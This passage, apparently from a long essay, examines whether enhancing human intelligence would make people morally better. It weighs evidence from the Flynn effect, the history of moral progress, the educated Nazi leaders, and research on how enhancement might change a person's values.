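A bigger weakness is that it doesn't compare highly intelligent people with everyone else. Suppose one in 10,000 people with an IQ above 145 works on the problem, and one in a million of everyone else. Almost no highly intelligent people would be working on it, but they would still be a hundred times more likely to do so than other people. Some of those who don't work on it may have thought about the danger and concluded that it is small. Others may agree that it is serious but prefer to do mathematics, in which case they lack motivation rather than judgement.

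tsvibt grouped strategic competence with wisdom, deep philosophical ability, understanding how other people think, and organising large groups. He guesses that each requires high intelligence and other, unknown traits. Intelligence can make up for a lack of those traits, but only inefficiently. For instance, a very bright person with no natural empathy might learn to understand others through hard work.

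For example, suppose a country has 50 million adults, and wisdom requires both an IQ of 130 and a trait that one person in a thousand has, whatever their IQ. About one person in fifty scores above 130, so a million people are clever enough and 1,000 of them are wise. If everybody gained 30 points, half the population would be clever enough by the old standard, and 25,000 people would be wise. Having 25 times as many wise people would be a large improvement if a few of them can guide everyone else. But almost 25 million clever people would lack the trait, and they would still outnumber the wise by 999 to one.

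These numbers are consistent with both sides of tsvibt's case. Enhancement would produce many more people able to solve the hardest problems and many more able to cause them. Which group mattered more would depend on whether people listened to the wise ones. If intelligence can partly replace the missing trait, the ratio between the groups would improve, but slowly if tsvibt is right that it takes a lot of intelligence to replace a little of that trait.

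### A test for wisdom

Another reader called the danger of capability without wisdom the strongest argument against enhancement, and wished for a "WQ" test that would measure wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence. He thought wisdom was easier to teach than intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genes, and that collecting enough data for a genetic method would take far too long. tsvibt replied that he was interested in measuring wisdom, and suggested that better ideas combined with some intelligence could increase it.

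A genetic score for wisdom would be hard to build with existing tests, because it needs data from hundreds of thousands of people and the Berlin method needs trained raters to assess every answer. Untrained raters would be cheaper, and Dong and colleagues note that they give fairly similar judgements. Self-report is cheaper still, but foolish people may sincerely rate themselves as wise. Even a cheap and accurate version of the Berlin test would give higher scores for tolerance of other people's values, so parents who chose an embryo using a genetic score based on it would be selecting for tolerance, whether or not they considered it part of wisdom.

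## Whether moral progress has followed rising intelligence

Average scores on IQ tests rose by nearly 30 points over the twentieth century, about as much as strong enhancement would add. If greater intelligence makes people better, people in 2000 should have behaved better than people in 1900, and in many ways they did. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the two changes are connected and calls the moral improvement a "moral Flynn effect". Schools, wages, medicine and governments also changed during the century, so this history is weak evidence that intelligence caused the improvement. But it is the only case in which the scores of whole societies have risen this much.

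### Pinker's argument

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker collected evidence that violence has declined over many centuries. In the fourteenth century, about 40 in every 100,000 Europeans died by homicide each year. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure was 1.3. Most of the world has given up human sacrifice, witch-burning, slavery and execution by torture. More recently, lynching, wife-beating and the spanking of children have become rarer in many countries.

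Pinker gives some of the credit to strong states, trade and empathy, but he thinks reason may have mattered most over the long run. Reasoning removes excuses for cruelty, since people who stop believing that Jews poison wells have one less reason to attack them. Drawing on Singer's "escalator of reason", he also thinks reasoning can change what people want. A man who tells his neighbour "it's bad for you to hurt me" has to justify the claim, and the justification will usually protect the neighbour too.

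He accepts Hume's point that reason can serve any goal, so he adds two conditions. People must care about their own welfare, and they must live among others who can affect it and follow their arguments. Both conditions hold between neighbours, but the second fails for chickens because they can't retaliate or argue.

Pinker considers IQ relevant because the gains were largest in abstract reasoning, which he thinks helps people look beyond their own position. He points out that Theodore Roosevelt, an educated man, said that nine out of ten Native Americans were better dead. Roosevelt never made the mental leap of judging people as individuals rather than by their race, which schools now teach to small children.

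Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, is more confident than Pinker. In Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, he argues that people who learned to class dogs and rabbits together as mammals also learned to class black and white people together as humans. But people can use the same skill to categorize a harmless shopkeeper as a "class enemy". Some of his evidence is also weak. He relies on a 2013 experiment in which reading literary fiction made people better at judging others' emotions, but later researchers failed to repeat that result. He also cites the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, who found that countries with higher test scores in the 1960s had more democracy and rule of law in the 1990s, after accounting for earlier prosperity. The end of Soviet control over well-schooled countries such as Poland and Hungary could explain part of that.

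Shermer predicted that the death penalty would probably die out in the 2020s, but Amnesty International recorded more than 1,500 executions in 2024, the most since 2015.

### What rose in the twentieth century

James Flynn, a moral philosopher, documented the rise in IQ in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, combines IQ test results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013.

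| Type of test | Gain per year | Gain over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0.41 points | 41 points |
| Spatial puzzles | 0.30 | 30 |
| Whole IQ test | 0.28 | 28 |
| Learned knowledge | 0.21 | 21 |

Taken literally, these gains mean that the average person of 1910 would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn rejected that conclusion in Scientific American's *The Flynn Effect* (2012) because he thought people's habits of mind had changed. American children in 1900, if asked what dogs and rabbits had in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer test-makers want is that both are mammals. In the 1920s the psychologist Alexander Luria told village headmen in Russia that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When he asked what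 colour the bears there were, the headmen said they had only ever seen brown bears, and that the question could be settled only by a witness, not by words.

Flynn thought the change had improved moral argument. His father, born in 1885, had a mild prejudice against black people. When Flynn and his brother asked what he would think if he woke up black, their father called it the dumbest thing they had ever said. According to Flynn, a modern racist would take the question seriously and try to give a consistent answer, perhaps that turning black would change him as a person. He would be reasoning better than Flynn's father did, but he would still be a racist.

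Flynn admitted he knew of no study measuring whether moral debate had improved. When the journalist Clint Witchalls asked him in *James R. Flynn* whether the rise in IQ was all gain, Flynn said that it was not, and that people can use their new habits to defend creationism and argue for nonsense in a more sophisticated way.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the gains are in general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence is whatever lies behind that pattern. According to *To g or Not to g?*, some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they are much larger on some tests than on others. Other researchers reply that uneven gains are to be expected because better living conditions let people specialise. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while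 the links between different tests weakened. In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, the summary of a lecture, Flynn objects that the question implies all-or-nothing progress, when some skills improved greatly and others hardly at all.

Pinker agrees that general intelligence didn't rise, so his argument is about abstract reasoning. That makes it harder to apply to enhancement. If a habit of abstract reasoning learned at school and work made people kinder, a child with edited genes who grew up in one of the villages Luria studied might never acquire it, and everyone else could acquire it without enhancement.

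### Comparing the dates

Several of the most important moral changes happened before anyone had an IQ score.

| Change | When | Measured IQ at the time |
|---|---|---|
| European homicide falls from about 40 to about 3 per 100,000 | 1300s to 1700s | No tests |
| Britain abolishes the slave trade, then slavery in most of its empire | 1807, 1833 | No tests |
| Two world wars and the Holocaust | 1914 to 1945 | Rising |
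| Homicide rate doubles in the United States | 1960 to 1980 | Rising |
| Factory farming spreads | Mainly after 1945 | Rising |
| Norway legalises same-sex marriage | 2008 | Falling among young men |

The criminologist Manuel Eisner put Europe's homicide rate in the eighteenth century at about 3.2 per 100,000, so only about 5% of the total fall from 40 to 1.3 came in the two centuries since. Even in proportional terms, which give more weight to the later decline, about three quarters of the fall came before 1800. Rising IQ scores can't explain the earlier fall unless reasoning had been improving for centuries before anyone measured it.

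Reason reports that Flynn and his colleague William Dickens suggested the IQ gains may have begun with the industrial revolution. If so, the early gains must have been slower than the modern rate of three points a decade. British campaigners founded their society against the slave trade in 1787, about twelve decades before 1910. At the modern rate, the average person in 1787 would have scored about 33 by today's standards, and a nation with that average could hardly have run a navy. Slower gains are possible, but no test results exist to show whether they happened.

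A better answer for Pinker is that arguments can spread without anybody becoming more intelligent. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered to win the prize, and did, but his research convinced him that somebody had to end the slave trade, and he spent much of his life trying. Clarkson fits Pinker's escalator of reason well. Thousands of people who could not have written his essay read his pamphlets and signed petitions.

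Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, also dates the change to the eighteenth century, and quotes the historian Katie Kelaidis's claim that nobody before the Enlightenment considered freeing all slaves. The claim is slightly overstated, since Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, condemned slaveholding outright, though he started no movement. If new ideas and cheap print ended slavery, reason did help to bring moral progress, but it doesn't follow that the average person had to become cleverer first. A few enhanced people might still make a difference as Clarkson did, by working out arguments for everyone else to use, although clever men in his time were also writing in defence of slavery.

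Moral progress did not track rising intelligence year by year in the twentieth century either. Americans gained about six IQ points between 1960 and 1980, while their homicide rate doubled. Pinker accepts such reversals, and says that if everything improved for everyone all the time, it would be a miracle and not progress. That is reasonable, but rising intelligence is not much use for forecasting the murder rate if it is compatible with both a halving and a doubling.

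### Where IQ scores fell

If rising scores improved morals, falling scores might make them worse. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites reviews that found falling scores in seven European countries and in thirteen countries worldwide. Norway is a good case because its army tested nearly every young man. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that scores rose among men born up to about 1975, then fell by a few points among those born up to 1991. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, so the cause must be a change in the men's surroundings rather than in which families had children.

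Norwegians did not become noticeably crueller. Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2008 and voted in 2019 to end fur farming. Surveys found growing acceptance of gay people and mostly warmer views of immigrants. Excluding the 2011 attacks, in which one man murdered 77 people, the homicide rate roughly halved between 1990 and the late 2010s. The politicians who passed these laws mostly belonged to generations whose scores had been rising, so younger people's attitudes are a better test. Younger people have generally been more tolerant of homosexuality than their elders.

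This is weak evidence against a simple version of Pinker's theory. If a 30-point gain had produced a century of moral change, a 3-point loss would undo only a tenth of it, and other causes could easily hide that. Pinker's theory is also about abstract reasoning, which Norwegians may have kept. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, the sharp drop in Norway was in arithmetic and vocabulary. One group of researchers blamed digital tools and outdated word lists.

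Germany could provide a better test. Its scores were still rising when Flynn spoke in 2012. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) later reported a decline in school students' reasoning with unfamiliar figures. Most of those students are still young, and even if their attitudes turn out to differ from their parents', it will be hard to separate the effect of the lower scores from that of the pandemic or social media.

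### Educated perpetrators

In January 1942, fifteen senior Nazi officials met at a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. More than half of them had doctorates, mostly in law. After the war, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave a German version of a standard IQ test to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128. Hermann Göring scored 138, and only the propagandist Julius Streicher scored below 110.

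These men show that high intelligence and a good education don't prevent people from organising genocide. That refutes the strong form of the prediction, if it covers everybody, but is little evidence for or against the weak form. Governments usually appoint educated people to senior posts, and a German civil servant of the time normally needed a law degree. A group of ministers and generals from almost any country would probably score well above average. To learn whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to take part, researchers would need the scores of people who refused, and nobody tested them. Some of those who resisted were educated. The theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer had a doctorate, and the students of the White Rose group wrote their leaflets with help from a philosophy professor.

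The defendants' scores don't show much of a pattern either. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of Germany's central bank, had the highest score, 143, and the court acquitted him. Streicher, who was hanged, had the lowest, 106. With 21 defendants, all chosen by prosecutors, this difference in outcomes could easily be chance.

The Nazi leaders' use of reasoning is more troubling for Pinker. In *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, Randal Hendrickson cites a 1943 speech at Poznań in which Heinrich Himmler used argument to help SS officers overcome their natural pity for Jews. Hendrickson also borrows the philosopher Gary Gutting's example of a man who believes that nobles may hit commoners. This man is as consistent as the nationalist who lets everyone put their own country first, provided he agrees that nobles would have been allowed to hit him had he been born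 a commoner.

Pinker might reply that better reasoning would have exposed the false beliefs about race and history on which Nazi ideology depended, but Göring's intelligence did not lead him to reject them. Intelligence also affects how much harm people can do once they hold such beliefs. The Holocaust needed lawyers to define the victims and engineers to design the crematoria. A society in which clever people are slightly less likely to be cruel could still suffer more cruelty if the clever people who are cruel are much more capable.

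### Other explanations of moral progress

Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833, less than two years after tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica. The revolt convinced some in London that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. American women won the vote, and black Americans won their civil rights, after decades of marches, strikes and arrests. In such cases, the people who were wronged forced others to pay attention. They used arguments as well as protest, but a government may give in to a strike without being convinced that the strikers are right.

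The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell emphasise security and institutions in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people evolved to respond to outsiders according to how dangerous they seemed. Hostility would have helped our ancestors survive where strangers brought disease or raided for food, but it would have been wasteful where strangers were safe. Police, hospitals and steady food supplies remove many of the cues that make people hostile, which makes tolerance easier. If this is right, a cleverer population under threat of war could treat outsiders worse than a less clever one at peace.

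In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss three further possibilities. Liberal values may suit modern economies and spread because the societies that hold them become rich. In that case, they would be less secure if machines took over human work. Countries may also adopt common values to avoid wars and make trade easier. Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, and Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War. Or the whole trend may have depended on chance. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the war.

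These causes are hard to separate from intelligence because they reinforce each other. Schooling improves abstract reasoning and raises wages. Higher wages pay for more schooling, and people who can read are easier to organise. A historian could reasonably give reasoning a share of the credit for moral progress. But to predict how enhanced people would behave, we need to know what greater intelligence would do on its own, and in the twentieth century it always rose alongside these other changes.

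### Sauer's case for a direction in history

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that this progress was not just luck, because social change is biased towards moral improvement, though nothing guarantees it and there is no final goal. Each generation copies its parents' rules imperfectly, and rules that serve nobody tend to get lost. People also imitate or move to places where life is better. Since a good life depends partly on safety, freedom and fair treatment, rules that provide these things should spread.

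His best example is the German town of Magdeburg, which gained trading privileges in the tenth century and gradually developed its own laws. In many places at the time, a whole family could be liable for a relative's crime. Magdeburg's laws stopped the authorities from holding a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. This was fairer, and it probably deterred crime better, because murderers could no longer shift part of the punishment onto their relatives. The town prospered, and more than 80 other cities copied its laws.

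Sauer expects moral progress to come in bursts that start slowly, speed up and then level off, after which a society may either decline or find a new way forward. People could object that there was no moral progress for most of human history. He replies that economic growth and science also barely advanced for thousands of years before they accelerated.

Sauer holds that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in individual minds. A citizen of Magdeburg did not have to be cleverer or kinder than his grandfather to live under a fairer law. Humans can make this kind of progress because they solve problems, learn from each other and store the solutions. More intelligent people might find better rules faster. If so, enhancement could improve how a society treats its members without much improving anyone's character.

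The theory's weakness is that people copy what works for them, which isn't always good. Slave plantations were profitable, and European colonists copied them across the Caribbean for two centuries. The people enslaved on them could not leave for a fairer island. Sauer also argues that social movements improve the world on balance, because only the successful ones change it much. But the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge changed it too, even though they failed in the end. Sauer allows for such episodes, and the long-term trend may still be upwards, but they can be very bad.

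### Judging the past by values it produced

Everyone who calls this history progress, including Pinker and Sauer, judges it by values that the same history produced. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this circularity problem as one reason why past progress is weak evidence about the future. Values have, trivially, moved towards the ones people hold now, and people naturally prefer those values. If history had led to different values, the people who held them would probably call that progress too.

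The problem is more serious for some changes than for others. A fourteenth-century bishop visiting present-day Oslo would be glad that so few people were murdered and that nearly all children survived. He would also find the churches half empty and men married to each other, and might conclude that Norwegians had lost their souls despite their comfort. He would agree with us that the fall in homicide is progress, but calling the change in sexual ethics progress requires a separate argument that our standards are better than his.

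Sauer replies that the same worry would apply to science, since people also judge old physics by the standards of new physics. He adds that modern values grew out of older ones, rather than replacing them arbitrarily, as people found that existing rules failed by their own standards. In 1852, for example, the former slave Frederick Douglass asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave, and judged Americans by the Declaration of Independence they were celebrating.

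Douglass is a good example, but not every change happened that way. Mormons gave up polygamy under government pressure. People can also think they have learned a lesson when their views have changed for the worse. A German who joined the Nazi party in 1933 might sincerely have said that he had seen democracy fail.

In a 2016 paper, the American philosopher Michael Huemer defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He argues that over the centuries very different societies have moved towards liberal values, by which he means respect for individuals, equality and a dislike of violence and coercion. The changes are also consistent with one another, since societies that gave up slavery went on to oppose torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that these values are correct and that people are slowly discovering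 this, as they discovered facts about nature. If he is right, more intelligent people might discover the remaining moral truths faster.

His argument depends on the convergence being real, but Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found the opposite in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). In World Values Survey data from 76 countries, values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, though neighbouring countries became more alike. The divergence was greatest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the same survey as evidence that societies shift towards secular and self-expressive values as they industrialise.

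Both findings could be true. Suppose acceptance of homosexuality rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another. Both countries have become more liberal, but the gap between them has doubled from 30 points to 60. Huemer could say that the second country is at an earlier stage and that forty years is short compared with the centuries he has in mind, but he would then be predicting convergence rather than explaining convergence that has already happened.

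His argument also requires societies to have reached liberal values independently, but many countries adopted them under pressure from Britain or the United States. Their agreement is poor evidence that the values are correct, just as matching answers from twenty students are poor evidence if nineteen copied from the twentieth. Sauer rejects the argument because he thinks people everywhere have always agreed on basic values, such as helping relatives and returning favours, so there was never the deep disagreement that realism is supposed to explain.

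### Regress, and wrongs that nobody protests against

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people overrate how much progress there has been, because people readily praise the end of slavery but find it awkward to call a respectable modern habit a moral decline. One of their examples of decline is the shift to smaller families, which assumes total utilitarianism, the view that a larger number of happy lives is better. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive, so on that view the shift has been an enormous loss. Few people would agree, but many would accept another of their examples, the rise in imprisonment.

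Factory farming is the clearest case against moral progress. It did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were sending more than 70 billion land animals to slaughter each year, many of them chickens raised in crowded sheds. Attitudes to some animals, such as dogs, improved over the same period. But if chickens can suffer, as the evidence suggests, this growth in the number of animals kept in such conditions may outweigh a good deal of human progress. Intelligence helped to build the system, because farmers could not have kept so many birds alive indoors without selective breeding, vaccines and automatic ventilation.

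Even if something has reliably driven moral progress so far, it may not resolve the moral questions that remain. Past victims of discrimination could strike, march and make speeches, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many of the remaining questions concern beings who can't. Chickens can't organise, and people who don't yet exist can't complain if nobody creates them. Future engineers might design digital minds that enjoy their servitude, which could still be wrong even though those minds would never object. Someone else has to notice such wrongs and care about them. More intelligent people might be better at noticing, since it takes hard thought to work out what a chicken feels. But during the century in which IQ scores rose by nearly 30 points, most people who learned how farms treat chickens kept buying chicken.

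## How enhancement could change a person's values

A kind woman might have an operation that adds 30 points to her IQ and come out less kind. Better reasoning would not necessarily correct this, because people reason from what they care about, and the operation would have changed what she cares about. So the prediction also depends on its fourth step, that an enhanced person's good values survive the enhancement.

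Not every change in values is a loss, though. After enhancement, the same woman might care about animals she used to ignore, and many people would call that moral growth.

### Telling drift from growth

The definition of value drift makes the earlier self the judge, since drift is a change that this self would not have endorsed. But the later self could judge instead, or the person could judge after idealised reflection. The three verdicts often differ:

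| Change | Earlier self | Later self | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul, who persecutes Christians, becomes the Apostle Paul | Against | For | Depends on whether Christianity is true |
| A young socialist inherits a fortune and loses his ideals | Against | For | Probably against, if comfort changed his mind and not argument |
| A medicine makes a patient gamble | Against | Often against | Against |
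| Harriet loses the spite she wishes she didn't have | For | For | For |

The first two cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Saul would have been appalled by his own conversion, so his values drifted by the definition, yet Christians regard him as a model of spiritual growth. A rule that people should keep their earlier values would block improvement as well as corruption. Derek Parfit's young socialist fears what money will do to him and tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

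The later self is a worse judge, because it will approve of almost any change that alters its standards as well as its wishes. Someone who took a pill that made him love killing would be glad he took it. Reflection is the best of the three in principle, but it is hypothetical, and there is no agreed answer to Carlsmith's question about which kind of reflection counts.

It may help to ask what caused a change in values. If a woman gives up fish because she has learned that fish feel pain, she could explain this to her earlier self, who could check the evidence. If a man stops visiting his mother because an implant has dulled his affection for her, he has learned nothing about her that he could tell his earlier self. The test is imperfect because money and age also change people's values without teaching them anything, and some of those changes are welcome.

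The idea of value drift does not fit embryo enhancement neatly, because embryos have no earlier values to drift from. Parents can only compare their child with the child they would otherwise have had. Drift then has to be judged across society, by asking whether people today would endorse the values of an enhanced generation.

### Why people cannot look ahead and check

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't always judge a choice by imagining how life would be afterward. This would limit the most obvious precaution a person could take before an enhancement. An experience can teach something that nobody could learn in any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit whose taste no description conveys. An experience can also change what a person most wants. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main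 example is having a first child. She also imagines people deciding whether to become vampires. Their friends who have already done it are delighted, but that may only be because becoming vampires changed what they like.

Tubig and Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, suggest that some cognitive enhancements belong in this category. They interviewed people at risk of dementia, who all had a close relative with the condition, about hypothetical brain implants that improve memory or language. Participants could discuss the ethics of such devices in general, but some struggled to picture themselves with one. Tubig and Klein first took this for a flaw in their method, but now think people may be unable to imagine some aspect of enhancement before experiencing it. A simpler explanation is that the participants lacked details, since nobody has built the devices.

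The difficulty matters because ordinary decision methods require a person to put a value on each outcome. Suppose Maya, a nurse, is considering an implant. She rates her present life at 70 out of 100, and would rate life with the implant at 80 if her values stayed the same. But there is a 60% chance that the implant would change her values and she would leave nursing and her old friends for mathematics. She now rates that life at 40, but after the change she would rate it at 90.

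The implant is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40, or 56, by Maya's present values, so she should refuse it. If she counts only how her changed self would value the changed life, it is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 90, or 86, so she should accept it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. If Maya gives her possible future self a weight of w, the implant is worth 56 + 30w, which is more than 70 when w is above about 47%. Paul objects that this treats a future self like another person whose wishes need balancing against one's own. Maya also has no obvious way to choose the weight, because her present and future selves would choose differently.

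Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty and two colleagues imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look. The first people to have an implant could similarly report back to everyone else. But looking in the box is safe to recommend because it doesn't change people's values. If an implant did change its users' values, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that other people should want it.

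### Treatments that change what people want

Reasoning and wanting aren't entirely separate in the brain, so a treatment aimed at one can alter the other. Doctors have seen this in Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Patients often take drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate it. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17.1% of those taking an agonist had a problem with compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating, compared with 6.9% of the rest. Doctors had chosen who got the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the problems often fade when the dose is lowered.

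These drugs may change a patient's motives without changing his moral judgement, since he can gamble away his savings and still believe that doing so is wrong. Deep brain stimulation, which sends small currents through electrodes implanted in the brain, can go further and change a person's tastes. A Dutch man with an obsessive disorder had little interest in Johnny Cash until doctors stimulated an area linked to reward, after which he wanted to hear almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

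That change was harmless, but others have been less so. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch Parkinson's patient who became manic and ran up serious debts when his stimulator was on. With it off, he was sane but severely disabled. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He therefore agreed, while sane, to become someone whose judgement he could not trust. Tubig and Klein also cite reports from patients that the psychological effects of stimulation changed their relationships.

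These patients were ill, and their electrodes were in or near circuits that handle movement, mood and reward. An implant for problem-solving, which nobody has yet built, might target other circuits. But engineers who wanted users to think harder for longer might be tempted to stimulate the circuits that control drive.

Genetic methods could also have side effects, some of them welcome. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with lower rates of attention deficit disorder and schizophrenia, and somewhat higher rates of autism. These conditions aren't moral failings, but the finding shows that selecting for IQ also selects for other features of the mind. Before choosing which variants to use, researchers could check whether they affect kindness, but only if they had a good way to measure it.

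### When the idea behind a value falls apart

People state their values in terms of things they believe in, such as the will of God, the honour of a family or the purity of a bloodline. If someone becomes cleverer and stops believing in one of these things, they have to base the value on something else or give it up. A man who keeps his promises because God commands it might lose his faith and decide either that promises matter because people rely on them or that they don't matter.

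Parfit described such a change in himself after he came to believe that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that he had felt shut inside himself, as if in a glass tunnel, and that the new belief freed him. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's lives. Śāntideva had argued that such a belief should have this effect.

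Rejecting the idea of a lasting self doesn't seem to make everyone less afraid of death or more generous. In 2018 Shaun Nichols and colleagues questioned Tibetan Buddhist monks in India, who firmly denied having a lasting self. The monks feared death more than the Hindus, Christians and non-religious people in the study, and were less willing to give up some of their own life to extend someone else's. Perhaps they had accepted the doctrine without gaining the insight that meditation is supposed to bring. Even so, the same belief accompanied generosity in one brilliant philosopher but not in a large group of monks, so it would be hard to predict how it would affect an enhanced person.

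Values can also outlast the beliefs that supported them. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues found in 2021 that people who had given up religion tended to remain more helpful than people who had never been religious. Habits and friendships may hold a value in place while a person works out a new justification for it. This suggests that someone who loses many beliefs within a few months of getting an implant is at greater risk of losing the values too than someone who loses those beliefs over twenty years.

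### Better excuses

As a young man, Benjamin Franklin gave up fish because he thought killing them was unprovoked murder. Then, on a voyage from Boston, he smelled fresh cod frying. He remembered seeing smaller fish inside the stomachs of larger ones, concluded that he might as well eat fish if they ate each other, and dined heartily. He joked in his autobiography that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for whatever one wants to do.

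A person's values change when they start to believe their own excuses. In 1958 the psychologist Judson Mills asked American schoolchildren how bad cheating was, then had them enter a contest in which some were strongly tempted to cheat. Afterwards, those who had cheated tended to be more lenient about cheating, while those who had resisted tended to be stricter. If an enhanced person finds excuses more easily, each excuse could lower their standards and make the next one easier to accept.

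Experiments on biased reasoning give little sign that clever people favour their own side more than others do, so such self-serving reasoning shouldn't be taken as the normal effect of intelligence. But other people may find an enhanced person's arguments harder to answer. Franklin's friends could have pointed out that he didn't normally base his morals on how cod behave. If an enhanced man defended his selfishness with an argument that took a week to follow, his friends might give up before they understood it.

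### Outgrowing other people

Decent behaviour depends partly on other people, who teach children what is right, notice lies, offer friendship and punish cheats. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that people might find it harder to pass on their values to someone much cleverer than they are, befriend him, tell when he is mistaken or deceiving them, or punish him effectively. He might also judge society too foolish to deserve his patience. tsvibt lists this among several worries, without necessarily sharing them, and was thinking mainly of people whom others should talk out of building dangerous AI.

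Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines without being punished. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats ran up more than 200 unpaid tickets each, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. The Scandinavians had apparently kept to the standards they brought from home, while the others had needed the threat of a penalty. An enhanced person who grew up with firm values might likewise keep them after sanctions stopped being a threat, though illegal parking is a small temptation compared with those an enhanced person may face.

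Less evidence exists about outgrowing friends. One of Tubig and Klein's participants brought up *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which an operation makes a man brilliant and cuts him off from the people around him. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth studied 12 children with IQs above 180, in work published in 1942, after her death. She thought many had trouble finding companions, and some became contemptuous of authority because they saw adults make mistakes. But her sample was small, and the children were rare enough to be alone, whereas enhanced children would have each other for company if enhancement became common.

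*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post about people who connect their brains to computers, recommends enhancing several people together, so that loneliness or one person's oddities don't change their values in strange ways. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that members of a close-knit group might share blind spots, check each other less and persuade outsiders to trust them too much. Both could be true, in which case enhanced people would need each other's company as well as friends outside the group.

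### Who goes first

The first people to use a risky technology are unlikely to be typical. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that they might be unusually reckless, selfish, overconfident or willing to break rules, because more cautious people would have stayed away. This affects which values are common among enhanced people without changing anyone's values, and an observer could easily mistake it for an effect of the enhancement. For example, if the first thousand users of an implant turned out to be arrogant, they might have been just as arrogant before the operation.

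A small Swiss study gives this idea some support. In 2015 Larissa Maier and colleagues compared about 25 healthy people who took Ritalin to improve their thinking with about 40 who took no stimulants. The users scored higher on Machiavellianism and the desire for new experiences, and lower on one measure of understanding other people's feelings. The drug could have contributed to these differences, but they are also what we would expect if manipulative people were keener to get ahead and so more likely to take it.

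Parents decide whether to enhance an embryo, and the child lives with the result. Reckless parents may pass on both their genes and their attitudes. tsvibt adds that some parents might expect their children to serve a cause, and that children persecuted for being enhanced could become selfish or hostile.

Selection of this kind should weaken as a technology becomes ordinary. When Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed Americans for a 2023 article in *Science*, 38% said they would probably use embryo screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top college, if it was free and safe. A group that large can't consist mainly of rebels. But the first users might have a lasting influence, because later users would learn from them what enhanced people are supposed to be like.

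### What society rewards

Able people have more careers to choose from, and many choose the ones that pay best. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that about 5% of men who left Harvard around 1970 were working in finance fifteen years later, compared with about 15% of those who left around 1990. Finance had become much more lucrative, and the later graduates were probably no greedier at 18 than the earlier ones.

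A career can change what a person cares about. In 2004 Kennon Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger reported that American law students began their course wanting to help their communities and enjoy their work. By the end of the first year, they cared less about service and more about appearance and other people's opinions. Medicine or teaching might change people's values differently, so the effect of enhancement would depend on which jobs were open to enhanced people and how those jobs changed them.

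*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that present societies give few rewards for work that benefits strangers in the distant future, so extra intelligence would add less to such work than to work that is rewarded now. It also argues that where fraud is common, honest people can't count on others to cooperate, so they may come to expect little of the future and care less about protecting it.

This is the easiest of the six mechanisms to observe today and the easiest to counter, because a government can change what it pays for. It isn't specific to enhancement, since generous salaries for work on neglected diseases would attract some clever people whether or not technology had made them clever.

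### Comparing the methods

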